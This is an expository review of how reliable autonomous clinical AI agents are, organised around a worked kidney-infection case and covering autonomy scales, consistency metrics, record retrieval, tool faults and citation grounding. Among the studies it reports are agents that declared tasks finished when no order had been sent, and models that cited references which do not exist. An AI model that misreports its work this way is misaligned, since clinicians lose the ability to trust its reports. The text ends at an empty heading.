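# Reliability and evidence grounding in autonomous clinical AI

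## What an autonomous clinical agent does and what reliability means

Autonomous clinical AI is software that takes a patient's history, orders tests, reaches a diagnosis and starts or changes treatment without a clinician approving each step. Most such systems run on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. A language model produces text one small piece at a time. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, including medical writing, by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts the next piece well. Further training steers it towards useful answers. Nothing in that process ties a statement to a source, so a model can hallucinate, which means producing a fluent statement that no document or fact about the patient supports.

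A model alone takes in text and returns text. Other software turns it into an agent by adding tools, memory and the ability to run repeatedly. The model writes a request, say for the patient's latest kidney test. The software runs the search and adds the result to the model's input, the model produces its next step, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) divides an agent's parts into planning, action, reflection (checking results and the agent's own behaviour) and memory. An agent's trajectory is the full record of its steps on one case, from the opening question to the last order.

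A clinical agent's most important tool is access to the electronic health record, the database in which a hospital or clinic keeps each patient's notes, test results, medicines and allergies, and in which clinicians place orders. Reading the record gives the agent facts about the patient, and writing to it can lead a nurse to draw blood or a pharmacist to dispense a drug. Even a full record is only evidence of the patient's condition. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition of a medical agent on this point. The agent never observes the underlying condition, only incomplete traces of it such as images and earlier reports, and it has to act on an estimate.

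### Degrees of autonomy

An AI system can have different degrees of autonomy in prescribing. At the lowest level, it only explains what an antibiotic does in general. At the next, it suggests a drug for a specific patient and leaves the rest to the doctor. With more autonomy, it writes the order but holds it until the doctor signs. Beyond that, it places the order immediately, and a doctor reviews the day's orders later. At the highest level, it places the order with no scheduled review.

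The American Medical Association (AMA) publishes, in *CPT Appendix S*, a scale that covers much of this range. CPT is the code set American physicians use to report their services, and the appendix, revised in May 2026, sorts software by its output and the role that output plays in care. Assistive software presents clinical data without drawing conclusions. Augmentative software computes something new from the data, such as a risk score. Autonomous software interprets the data with no physician involved at the time, and the AMA divides it into three levels. At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment and a physician decides whether to follow it. At Level II, the software goes ahead unless someone stops it, and it must leave "a reasonable opportunity to negate the impending action", for instance through an alert. At Level III, the software starts treatment automatically and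 continues unless a physician steps in.

The scale has practical weight. By 2026 the AMA's panel had accepted 43 codes classified under it, up from one in 2021, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. But the scale is vague in places that matter for safety. The AMA does not specify how long a reasonable opportunity lasts, so it could mean thirty seconds on a crowded ward or an hour in a quiet clinic. Level III calls for physician oversight "typically over multiple interventions", without specifying how many treatments may be given before anyone reviews them. The scale applies the word "autonomous" even to Level I software, which only gives advice, yet it has no level for a system that nobody reviews. The AMA also deliberately leaves "AI" undefined.

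Other scales divide autonomy differently. The scale in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) stops at agents that draft orders and queue them for sign-off. Zhu and colleagues' scale extends to end-to-end operation in which people step in only for exceptions, and they found no system that fully reaches that level. However, their survey concentrates on medical imaging, and narrower permissions already exist. Utah, for example, had just begun to pilot AI-supported prescribing when Handler (2026) wrote *Clinical AI Has Boomed*. Labels in everyday use are even less precise. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) analysed 8,532 registered studies and counted 6 semi-autonomous trials under one labelling and 184 under another.

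*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), a paper on diagnostic agents in sub-Saharan Africa, offers a plainer test based on whether a human must review the system's output before it leads to clinical action. An autonomous clinical agent has no such requirement. It carries a clinical task through several steps and acts on the result without approval of each step, which corresponds roughly to Level II and above on the AMA's scale.

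### A patient with fever and flank pain

A 68-year-old arrives at an emergency department with fever and pain in one flank. The health record shows reduced kidney function and a past reaction to penicillin, without details of the reaction. The likely cause is a kidney infection, which doctors see often and can usually cure, but an agent could still make mistakes at every stage of the case.

The agent first takes a history, asking about vomiting, confusion, earlier urine infections, recent antibiotics and, above all, what the penicillin reaction was, because the record can list a rash sixty years ago and a collapse last spring in the same way. About 10% of Americans report a penicillin allergy. According to the review *Evaluation and Management of Penicillin Allergy*, clinically significant hypersensitivity is uncommon (under 5%), and 80% of people with the antibody-driven form tolerate the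 drug again after a decade. NICE, England's guideline body, says in its *Summary of the evidence* on kidney infection that many penicillin allergy labels come from a skin rash during a childhood course of the drug.

The next step is testing. NICE recommends taking a urine sample before the first dose of antibiotic, because the laboratory needs to grow the bacteria and find out which drugs kill them. An agent that orders the drug before the sample may lose that information. Blood tests, blood pressure and alertness help to show whether the patient has sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure in response to infection.

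The diagnosis therefore has two parts, the kidney infection and the presence or absence of sepsis. Doctors recognise sepsis partly by a rise in an organ-failure score that includes kidney function. This patient's kidneys worked poorly before the infection, so a bad result today may reflect that earlier problem or sepsis, and only earlier results in the record can show which. Treatment depends on whether the patient has sepsis. According to the text reproduced by Guideline Central, the Infectious Diseases Society of America (IDSA) puts carbapenems, a broad class of antibiotics, among the first options for a complicated infection with sepsis and advises other drugs for one without sepsis.

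Choosing the antibiotic is difficult because each option carries risks. Co-amoxiclav contains a penicillin. Cephalosporins are chemically related to penicillins, and about 2% of cases cross-react. *Anaphylactic Shock Probably due to a Cross‐Reaction Between Cefuroxime and Piperacillin* describes a patient who died. Avoiding the whole family also has risks, and *Cephalosporin use and patient outcomes following removal of penicillin–cephalosporin cross-reactivity alerts* lists treatment failure, resistance, longer hospital stays and higher mortality among them. Ciprofloxacin, a fluoroquinolone, and gentamicin both avoid the allergy problem, but ciprofloxacin can cause disabling and sometimes irreversible side effects, and gentamicin can damage kidneys that are already weak.

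The guidelines also disagree on the order of preference. NICE lists cefalexin, a cephalosporin, as a first-choice oral antibiotic and allows ciprofloxacin, a fluoroquinolone, only when the other first choices are unsuitable. According to The Hospitalist's summary of the 2025 IDSA guideline, the IDSA lists fluoroquinolones among its preferred oral drugs and cephalosporins among the alternatives. Two careful doctors could therefore choose different drugs and both be right, which makes it harder to score an agent against a single correct answer.

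The dose depends on kidney function, because the kidneys clear many antibiotics from the blood and a standard dose can accumulate when they work poorly. For gentamicin, NICE bases the first dose on body weight and then requires adjustment to the measured blood level. The last decision is whether to treat the patient in hospital or at home. NICE advises hospital for anyone with signs of sepsis, and asks clinicians to consider referral for patients who cannot keep fluids and medicines down or who have a higher risk of complications. Everyone else goes home with instructions to seek help if their symptoms do not improve within 48 hours.

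### Four properties that are easy to confuse

If an agent decides correctly for 90% of patients like this one, its accuracy is 90%, which is an average over cases. Reliability is how dependably the agent gives correct and safe results across patients, repeated runs and changed conditions. An agent is unreliable, whatever its accuracy, if it admits the patient in four runs and sends the same patient home in the fifth, or if it changes the drug because the patient wrote "my side hurts" instead of "flank pain".

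*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistent an agent's results are when it repeats the same task. For each task, the measure takes the share of runs that succeed, *p*, and computes (2*p* − 1)², then averages this over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds in half the runs. A steady agent that always succeeds with nine patients in ten and always fails with the tenth scores 1. An erratic agent that succeeds in 90% of runs with every patient scores (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64. Both are 90% accurate, but testers can learn which patients the steady agent fails with and keep those patients away from it, whereas the erratic agent may fail with any patient. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test of agents in realistic health records, uses a measure called Pass^3, the estimated chance that three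 runs all succeed, which also separates the two agents. It would be 90% for the steady agent and 0.9³, or about 73%, for the erratic one.

Agents often perform inconsistently when they repeat a task. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task and found that overall reliability had improved only a little while accuracy rose. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it in all five runs. Those tasks came from general assistance and customer service, but *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) reports something similar for five identical runs of the model GPT-5.6 Sol on questions about patient records. Depending on the test set and on how the model received its evidence, the score stayed the same across all five runs for 70.5% to 84.5% of questions, but the set of answers stayed the same for only 29.7% to 74.9%. Answers that earn the same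 score can still differ, and a different drug order means a different treatment. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) therefore argues that clinical tests should rerun each case and compare the orders as well as the verdicts.

Safety concerns the harm an agent does when it is wrong. An accuracy figure counts prescribing a ten-day course where seven days would do as one error, the same as sending a septic patient home. An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 90% of the decisions it makes with 90% confidence should be correct. Rabanser and colleagues treat both safety and calibration as parts of reliability, but an agent can have one without the other, as two invented systems show. Each sees 1,000 patients with suspected kidney infection and decides correctly for 900. System A reports lower confidence on most of the cases it gets wrong, while System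 B reports 90% for every patient. B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for identifying the cases it gets wrong. When each system hands 150 patients to a doctor, A selects the ones it is least sure of and B in effect selects at random.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions out of 1,000 | 900 | 900 |
| Patients it hands to a doctor | 150 | 150 |
| Wrong decisions among those | 80 | 15 |
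| Wrong decisions it acts on | 20 | 85 |
| Typical error | antibiotic course too long | septic patient sent home |

Both systems handle 85% of cases themselves, a share called coverage. B acts on more than four times as many errors, and each one is worse. B lacks discrimination, the ability to give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models had become noticeably better calibrated, but their discrimination had not improved on the general-assistance tasks. They conclude that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant and still be unacceptable on its own.

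Ye and colleagues go further and prefer an agent that handles a fifth of the work with 99% accuracy to one that handles four fifths with 80% accuracy. Per 1,000 patients, the first agent makes 2 errors instead of 160 but leaves 800 patients for doctors to see instead of 200.

An agent can also err by omission. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) measured the harm that AI recommendations could cause in real consultations between physicians and specialists, with "do nothing" as a comparison. According to the summary in *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), the potential for severe harm reached 24.6% of cases across 20 language models and 4 medical tools that search documents before answering, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. For the 68-year-old, an omission might be failing to ask about penicillin or to get a urine culture.

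### What makes a decision high-stakes

How much an error matters depends on how severe the harm is, whether anyone can reverse it, and how long people have to notice. An antibiotic course that runs three days too long is minor by all three measures. The wrong tablet for a stable patient is more serious, but someone can correct it when the culture result arrives or at the 48-hour check. Gentamicin builds up over days, and blood tests can detect this if someone orders them, whereas a severe allergic reaction can kill within minutes.

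The degree of autonomy matters because review after the fact protects only against mistakes that cause harm slowly enough for the reviewer to intervene. A doctor who reviews an agent's orders every evening can shorten an antibiotic course, but is too late to prevent an allergic reaction and perhaps too late to help a septic patient who went home at noon.

Doctors already demand more certainty as the stakes rise. For septic shock, the IDSA recommends a drug that works against at least 90% of the relevant bacteria in local laboratory data. For sepsis without shock the figure is 80%, and for patients without sepsis the IDSA makes no recommendation on using such data. A choice that follows the 80% rule can still start up to one in five septic patients on a drug that does not work, so a bad outcome does not prove that the agent or doctor chose badly.

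Safeguards can act at several points in such a case. The agent can draw its facts from this patient's history, results, medicines and allergies (patient-record grounding). It can also base each recommendation on an identifiable guideline, trial or drug reference (evidence grounding). Both usually involve retrieval, a search that gives the model relevant passages before it answers. Designers can limit how much an early mistake affects later steps. A confidence signal, a number that tracks how likely a decision is to be correct, can trigger deferral, in which a clinician takes over the doubtful case. Separate software, from simple dose limits to a second agent that supervises the first, can stop an order before it reaches the pharmacy. Clinicians can review what the agent proposes or has done, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite other information that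 should lead one to reject it, makes that review less reliable.

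## Getting the patient's facts right

To treat the 68-year-old, an agent needs facts that no textbook contains, such as the patient's kidney function last spring and how the patient reacted to penicillin. The system has to move each fact from the record into the model's input and each order back into the record. Patient-record grounding can fail at any step.

### From the query to the order

Agents commonly access patient records through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard for exchanging health data between programs. For example, an agent might query the record server for a patient's levels of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. The model has to match each returned value to the right patient and date. The agent later sends its orders to the same server.

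The query itself can be faulty. In *ART*, Mantravadi, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026) traced some wrong laboratory values to agents that did not ask the server to sort results by date. After they added an instruction to sort by date to the prompt, correct lookups rose from 42.5% to 100% for GPT-4o-mini and from 54.5% to 100% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both models from 2024. Newer models may well sort without the instruction, but the error is hard to notice because the outdated value is a real result from the right patient.

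An old creatinine value can mislead the agent in two opposite ways. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a test in which agents audit real hospital records, applies international criteria for acute kidney injury. Creatinine must rise by at least 0.3 mg/dL above baseline or reach 1.5 times the baseline, and the preferred baseline is the lowest value from 3 to 12 months before admission. Suppose our patient's creatinine is 1.9 mg/dL today, and was 1.7 five months ago and 1.1 six years ago. The rise from 1.7 is 0.2, so the kidneys are about as weak as before. If the agent uses 1.1 as the baseline, it finds a rise of 0.8, which looks like a sudden injury and points towards sepsis. If it mistakes the 1.1 for today's value, it concludes that the kidneys are healthy and may order too much gentamicin.

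Free text is harder to query than laboratory values. Search software usually ranks passages by how closely they resemble the query. *MedBeads* (2026), a proposal for reorganising health records, points out that a laboratory result may look nothing like the name of the drug whose safety it changes, while a retracted diagnosis still matches the query well. *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025) scores retrieval by recall, the share of relevant entries that the agent retrieves, and precision, the share of retrieved entries that are relevant. For an allergy, recall matters far more, because missing one sentence can kill the patient, while an irrelevant page mostly adds reading time.

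If a penicillin reaction is mentioned only in an old discharge letter, an agent that queries the structured allergy list may treat the empty result as "no allergies". Human prescribers can miss allergies this way too. Bakor and Ramírez (2026), in *Discrepancies and Quality of Medication Allergy Documentation*, compared hospital and primary-care records for 223 patients in Madrid with known drug allergies. For 94 of them only the hospital system listed an allergy, for 36 only the primary-care system did, and for 5 the information existed only in free text. The other 88 had entries in both systems, but for 12 of them the two systems listed entirely different drugs. One patient went into anaphylactic shock after receiving amoxicillin because nobody had entered the allergy in the electronic record, so no alert appeared.

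Even good retrieval cannot correct a false entry in a patient's record, and AI now writes some of those entries. *One note in three* (2026) checked notes from three AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and write it up. The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medicines, and the second largest consisted of invented details about the patient's identity. One scribe described a patient who gave his name as John Smith as "a 32-year-old woman". The scribes were not linked to patient records, which would have supplied the name and sex.

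The agent must also notice when data belong to someone else. *Clinical Agents Don't Care* asked six models to copy diagnosis codes from emergency visits into a patient's record, with the option of entering "unknown". It then gave one visit in a batch another patient's header or changed one digit of its record number. GPT-4.1 flagged the swapped header in 17.4% of runs and never caught the changed digit. Ordinary software that compares record numbers catches a one-digit difference every time, so there is little reason to leave this check to the model.

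Writing back to the record can also fail silently. *Same Patient, Different Order* describes small models that sent some orders to the wrong address on the record server. The server rejects such orders, but the simulated environment reported them to the agent as successful. In other cases, the agent never sent the order. With one model at a setting that adds randomness, 26 of 43 tasks produced an order in some of five identical runs but not in others. Those 26 tasks included 72 runs without an order, and in 61 of them the agent declared the task finished.

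### When the tools fail

In the work discussed so far, the tools mostly worked when the agent called them, but real hospital software sometimes goes down, changes its interface or loses responses. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that plants such faults (MedToolFault) and a software layer between the agent and its tools that tries to recover from them (MedGuard).

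| Fault | What the agent might see in our case | What MedGuard does |
|---|---|---|
| Interface change | The server rejects the creatinine query because a search term has a new name | Looks up the new name in the server's public description and repairs the query |
| Temporary outage | An error instead of a result | Repeats the query a limited number of times |
| Stale or incomplete data | An old creatinine value as the latest one | Reads again from the authoritative source and fetches any further pages of results |
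| Wrong patient | Another patient's creatinine | Checks the patient reference on each result and reads again |
| Conflicting sources | A preliminary value that differs from the final one | Keeps only final, amended or corrected results |
| Uncertain write | A timeout after the gentamicin order | Compares the orders in the record before and after |

The tasks came from MedAgentBench, a simulated health record with about 100 patients. Zhan and colleagues counted a run as a safe success only if the answer was right and the record contained the required change and no forbidden one, such as a duplicate order. They scored 127,861 runs in total. The main experiment covered nine configurations of eight open models, none larger than 14 billion parameters. To separate fault handling from general weakness, they looked at the tasks that each configuration had solved without faults. With faults added,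 the unguarded agents failed in 32.2% to 67.8% of runs on those tasks.

MedGuard raised safe success on these tasks by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points, with the largest gain for Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode. Over all tasks, that model succeeded 87.8% of the time without faults, 44.8% with faults, and 88.6% with faults when MedGuard was used.

In the timeout fault, the server reported that the outcome of an order was unknown. It had carried out the order in 60 runs per configuration and had not in another 60. An agent that always retries will duplicate the order in the first case, and one that never retries will leave the patient untreated in the second. With a simple retry rule, Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode created 51 duplicates in the 60 runs where the order had gone through. For our patient, a duplicate could mean two doses of a drug that weak kidneys clear slowly. Because the message is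 identical in both cases, an agent can't use medical knowledge to tell them apart, and even a much stronger model would need to check the record.

MedGuard lists the matching orders before it sends a new one and lists them again after a timeout. If exactly one new order has appeared, it treats the write as successful. If none has appeared, it sends the order once more. If several have appeared, or the check itself fails, it treats the outcome as unresolved. MedGuard created no duplicate orders in these runs for any of the nine configurations.

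Zhan and colleagues tested whether a good prompt could do the same job as MedGuard by giving agents a checklist for verifying identities, evidence and orders, along with access to the same tools. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model added for follow-up tests, succeeded in 70.0% of faulted runs without help, 69.4% with the checklist and 92.2% with MedGuard. MedGuard had a similar advantage over the checklist with two of the other three models, but no clear advantage with Llama-3.1-8B. On a separate set of questions that only required reading, it had no clear advantage over the checklist with any of the four models.

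The method assumes that new orders show up immediately and that the agent is the only one writing. A busy hospital will often break these assumptions. When the experimenters briefly hid a successful order from the check, all four models they tested failed all 60 runs. With a second writer active, GPT-OSS-20B still failed half of its 120 runs. In practice, a nurse might enter the same gentamicin order while the agent waits for an answer. MedGuard also relies on the benchmark's clearly marked authoritative source, which not every hospital system has.

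Completing more tasks did not always mean a safer record. Among 202 faulted runs that required an action, MedGuard cut the number with forbidden changes from 67 to 5 for Gemma-3-12B but raised it from 22 to 71 for Phi-4-mini. The increase may have occurred because a guard that helps a weak model get past a failed lookup also lets it go on to write an order, which may be wrong. On tasks from another dataset, Qwen3.5-9B's forbidden changes fell from 12 to zero with MedGuard, but its successes also fell, from 481 to 297 out of 732. MedGuard had replaced detailed error messages with a generic one, and the agent kept repeating invalid requests.

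### Reading a long record

Even if every tool works, the agent may have to find its facts in hundreds of pages. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026) tested this at a university hospital in Munich. Multiple myeloma is a bone marrow cancer that doctors treat for years with one drug combination after another, so each decision depends on a long history. The hospital's 811 myeloma patients had a median of 55 documents each. The main test used 469 questions about 100 of these patients. Two oncologists answered each question independently, and a senior haematologist settled their disagreements.

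The researchers compared four ways of giving the patient's record to the same open model, gpt-oss-120b. Simple retrieval searches once and gives the model the best matches. Iterative retrieval rewrites the query and searches again until the evidence seems sufficient. The full-record method skips searching and fills the model's input with documents, newest first. The agent plans its searches, filters by document type and date, and selects from a library of written instructions for different kinds of question. The table shows each method's percentage agreement with the experts.

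| Method | All questions | Single lookup | Events over time | Several criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple retrieval | 71.5 | 79.0 | 74.4 | 48.9 |
| Iterative retrieval | 75.4 | 82.4 | 77.6 | 55.4 |
| Full record | 75.8 | 85.0 | 75.7 | 55.7 |
| Agent | 79.6 | 86.1 | 79.5 | 65.1 |

The agent's lead is real, but most of it came from the instruction library. Without the library, overall agreement dropped to 76.6%, and agreement on the hardest questions dropped from 65.1% to 53.3%. The lead also depended on the model. When the researchers switched to gemma-4-31B, iterative retrieval reached 82.4% and the agent 81.6%, so a better model with ordinary retrieval beat the agent's score in the main test.

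The agent's errors are more worrying than its average results. In the run that the haematologist examined, the agent answered 12.2% of questions incorrectly, close to the 13.6% on which the oncologists had disagreed with each other. But 57.8% of the agent's errors could have changed a treatment decision, compared with 18.8% of the oncologists' disagreements. Of the agent's 33 serious errors, 14 were on the simplest questions.

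Two reviewers checked the citations in 96 of the agent's answers and found 18 answers whose cited documents gave no support. In 83% of those 18, the search had missed the relevant document. In the other 17%, the agent had retrieved the document but not used it. Moll and colleagues conclude that simple lookups fail mainly during the search, while questions with several criteria fail when the model has to combine what it found.

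A model can ignore a passage in its input because, at each step of producing text, it gives some parts of the input more weight than others, and a passage with little weight has little effect. An agent could retrieve the letter about the penicillin reaction along with thirty other documents and still order co-amoxiclav because it gave more weight to the empty allergy list.

Researchers often attribute this to "lost in the middle", the tendency of models to use information at the start and end of a long input better than information in the middle. The best evidence from real patient records is weaker than its headline number suggests. Basu (2026), in *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning*, divided patients' timelines into ten parts and found a gap of 21.9 percentage points between the best-scoring part and the worst. However, the worst part was 70–80% of the way through,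 not in the middle, and the middle as a whole scored only 2.0 points below the edges. The six models tested were also old or small.

Basu also reports that a small model answered only 2.6% of questions correctly when a keyword search was counted as having found the supporting sentence. In many of these cases, the model probably never received the evidence. The search counted as successful if a sentence shared a single word of four or more letters with the correct answer, which happened for 98.8% of questions. By a stricter test of meaning, it succeeded for 45.8%.

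A larger input does not remove the problem. *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (2025) found that models did better with only the relevant notes than with all of them, although the full record was still better for reasoning over time. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026) likewise argues that room for more text alone does not help a model find scattered evidence. Adding tasks to the same input also lowers accuracy. In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads* (Klang, Omar and colleagues, 2026), a single agent's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 16.6% as its batch grew from 5 tasks to 80. When a coordinating program gave each task to a separate agent, accuracy fell only from 90.6% to 65.3%.

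Long records also contain contradictions. Moll and colleagues gave their agent fixed rules for resolving them. It prefers the most recent document, and it prefers a treatment the patient received to one a doctor planned. These rules suit questions about cancer drugs. For allergies, preferring the most recent document could be dangerous, because a hurried note of "no known allergies" would override an older letter describing a collapse. The risk is greater because clinicians often start a note by copying the previous one, so a statement with today's date may be years old.

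Clinical AI systems need a separate answer for missing data. Moll and colleagues' agent had to distinguish "no" from "not documented", which many systems fail to do. In a shorter account of *CliniCARE-Bench*, Chatrath, Zhu and Xue (2026) describe a patient with liver disease, confusion and fluid in the abdomen. Infection of that fluid is the most dangerous possible cause of the confusion, but nobody had sampled it, so the record could not settle the cause. Of 16 systems, 13 gave a definite answer anyway. Seven used blood cultures, urine cultures and a chest X-ray to rule out infection, although none of these test the fluid.

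### What a traceable record should hold

A reviewer can catch such mistakes only if the agent records where each fact came from. Chatrath and colleagues count a claim as supported only if the cited evidence backs it and belongs to the right patient, hospital visit and time. For our patient, a record that meets this standard might look like the one below, with the patient's record number on every row so that software can compare the numbers.

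| Fact or action | Source | Time | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine 1.9 mg/dL | Laboratory result, this visit | Sample taken today at 10:40 | Final |
| Baseline creatinine 1.7 mg/dL | Laboratory result, clinic visit | Five months ago | Final |
| Collapse after penicillin | Discharge letter, free text | Last spring | Not in the allergy list; patient confirms it |
| No earlier urine culture | Search of all laboratory cultures | Searched today at 10:52 | Empty result |
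| Gentamicin, first dose | Order number on the server | Sent today at 11:05 | One order found after a timeout |

The row for the missing culture matters as much as the others. An empty result is evidence of absence only if the agent searched the right place, for the right patient and over the right dates, so the record has to include the search. The agent also has to distinguish when a doctor orders a scan or drug from when the patient gets it, which can be hours later. Chatrath and colleagues treat confusing the two times as a prohibited shortcut. When they gave credit only for correct verdicts reached without prohibited shortcuts, the accuracy of the 16 systems fell by between 4.8 and 14.8 percentage points.

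Developers have considerable control over traceability. Chatrath, Zhu and Xue found that citation precision depended on the software around the model and hardly changed between small and leading models, whereas correctness depended on the model. An answer can therefore have precise citations and still be wrong. In the myeloma study, the cited documents fully supported 26 of the 48 sampled answers that differed from the experts' answers, although the haematologist judged some differing answers defensible or even correct. An agent that reports no allergies and cites the empty allergy list has cited its source accurately, and only its search log would show that it never opened the discharge letter. Withholding the history as a stress test can show whether the agent's decision depends on it.

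## Basing decisions on medical evidence

Suppose the agent has the 68-year-old's facts right: weak kidneys, a collapse after penicillin last spring and no earlier urine culture. It also needs medical knowledge to choose an antibiotic. The model learned much of this in training, but training stops at a fixed date, so developers add retrieval from current documents and have the model cite the passages it receives.

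### From the question to the citation

Developers first choose a collection of documents for the agent to search. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn et al., 2025) combined 23.9 million PubMed articles with textbooks, Wikipedia and 723,000 passages from clinical guidelines. A larger collection is more likely to contain the answer, but also an outdated version of it. If the collection contains both the current guideline on kidney infection and last decade's, and the old one isn't marked as withdrawn, the agent can quote the old one correctly and order a drug that many local bacteria now resist.

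Some medical papers cite studies that don't exist. *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (Eye on Optics, 2026) reports that an audit in The Lancet found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 biomedical papers, and that the rate had grown more than twelvefold since 2023. The affected papers are a tiny share of the 2.5 million audited, but an agent that relies on a paper's reference list could cite a study that never took place.

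Next, the system needs a query. In the most common set-up, which *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes, software splits the documents into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software converts the query in the same way and looks for the closest passages. The query "antibiotic for kidney infection" will find many passages, but it leaves out the patient's penicillin reaction, weak kidneys and possible sepsis.

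Kim and colleagues tried an established remedy, in which the model drafts an answer and the software uses the draft to search for evidence. This improved results overall, but it also makes the search depend on the model's first guess. In one child's case, the draft favoured parvovirus, so the search missed the evidence for the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis, an infection spread by ticks.

A passage that ranks high can still be useless. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and the smaller of the two models used them in its answer. The mismatch is less obvious in our patient's case. A trial of ciprofloxacin in young women with healthy kidneys would rank high because it shares most of its vocabulary with the query, but its dose and safety results come from a very different population.

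The model receives only the top-ranked passages. Kim and colleagues passed on the top 16 for each of 200 questions, half from real patients and half in the style of medical exams. Medical students judged that only 21.8% of these passages contained a fact needed for an adequate answer. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 did. On average, the passages covered 40.7% of the essential facts. Passing on more passages raised coverage slowly and added irrelevant text.

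Some questions have no answer in any collection. Guidelines cover kidney infection, penicillin allergy and poor kidney function, but there may be no trial comparing antibiotics in patients who have all three and may also be septic. The ranking software still returns 16 passages, because it picks the closest ones even when none answers the question. Kim and colleagues later added a filter that can reject every passage, but the model then answers without any. An agent that acts alone should record that it found no direct evidence and treat that as a reason to hand the case over.

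A model can give the wrong answer even when the right passage is in its input. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 changes to guideline recommendations. Each model received the old recommendation and the text of the updated guideline, and another model graded the answers. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the changes, but its answers fully incorporated only 77.9% of them, and 91.6% of its answers were clinically correct.

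Typical errors included leaving out a condition or misstating which patients were eligible. For example, if a guideline used to recommend ciprofloxacin freely and now allows it only when other drugs are unsuitable, an agent could mention the change but omit that condition. Not all omissions are this serious. Two clinicians reviewed 300 answers from a small model, Qwen3-4B, deliberately sampled to include many problem cases. They judged 144 answers incomplete, and 61 of those clinically incorrect. Telling the model to prioritize the revised text reduced the share of answers with leftover outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3%, but did not significantly increase the share of changes it carried over in full.

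The last step in basing a decision on evidence is citing it. In Kim and colleagues' study, GPT-4o gave 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that had used that dose but had not examined its safety.

### What a citation can establish

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a source: whether it exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. The third covers both the quality of the evidence and its fit with the patient, and it helps to treat these as two properties because either can fail without the other.

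| Property | A failure in our case | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | The agent cites a cephalosporin trial that nobody ran | Look it up in a database |
| It supports the claim | The trial measured cure rates, but the agent cites it for kidney safety | Compare the sentence with the passage |
| It is good evidence | The source describes a single patient | Examine the study design and the grade of evidence |
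| It applies to this patient | The trial excluded people with weak kidneys | Compare the trial's entry criteria with the patient's record |

Ordinary software can do most of the first check. The second requires reading, which another model can partly do. The last two require clinical judgement, and working links at the end of an answer are not evidence that it passes either.

SourceCheckup, a 2025 evaluation, tested whether the sources that language models cite support the models' medical statements. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, valid links did not guarantee a fully supported answer, even for models with retrieval.

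Researchers usually score citations, like retrieval, by precision and recall. Suppose the search for our patient returns 16 passages, and 5 of them are relevant, meaning they contain information needed for the decision. The answer cites 4 passages, 2 of them relevant. Precision is the share of cited passages that are relevant, here 2 out of 4, or 50%. Recall is the share of relevant passages that the answer cites, here 2 out of 5, or 40%. One of the three relevant passages it left out might be the one on dosing for patients with weak kidneys.

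Other researchers calculate recall from the answer instead, as the share of its statements that the citations fully support. If an answer makes 8 factual statements and its citations fully support 6, recall is 75%. The two versions detect different problems, so an agent's developers should report both. For example, citations can fully support every statement in an answer that leaves out a passage containing a warning.

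Kim and colleagues used the first version. They tested GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, each with and without retrieval. Newer models have since superseded both. Eighteen medical experts made 80,482 judgements.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Citation precision | 41.3% | 43.0% |
| Citation recall | 48.5% | 27.4% |
| Essential facts covered by the cited passages | 30.6% | 22.1% |
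| References that matched no retrieved passage | 11.1% | 34.5% |
| Answers without any factual error, no retrieval | 68.0% | 39.5% |
| Answers without any factual error, with retrieval | 62.0% | 38.5% |

More than half of the passages each model cited were irrelevant. The experts counted a passage as relevant if it contained any fact essential to the question, even if that fact did not support the sentence carrying the citation. Precision could therefore be even lower by SourceCheckup's stricter standard. The models themselves generated the references that matched no retrieved passage. The researchers looked up a sample of these by hand and could not verify that 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's existed.

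Retrieval also led the models to omit essential facts. When the search found no support for such a fact, Llama scored 39.4% on including it, compared with 46.7% for the same facts without retrieval. Llama could apparently produce some of these facts on its own but left them out because the retrieved passages did not mention them. In our case, an agent that would normally warn about gentamicin in patients with weak kidneys might omit the warning because the 16 passages it retrieved, all about cure rates, did not mention the risk.

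### Good evidence for the right patient

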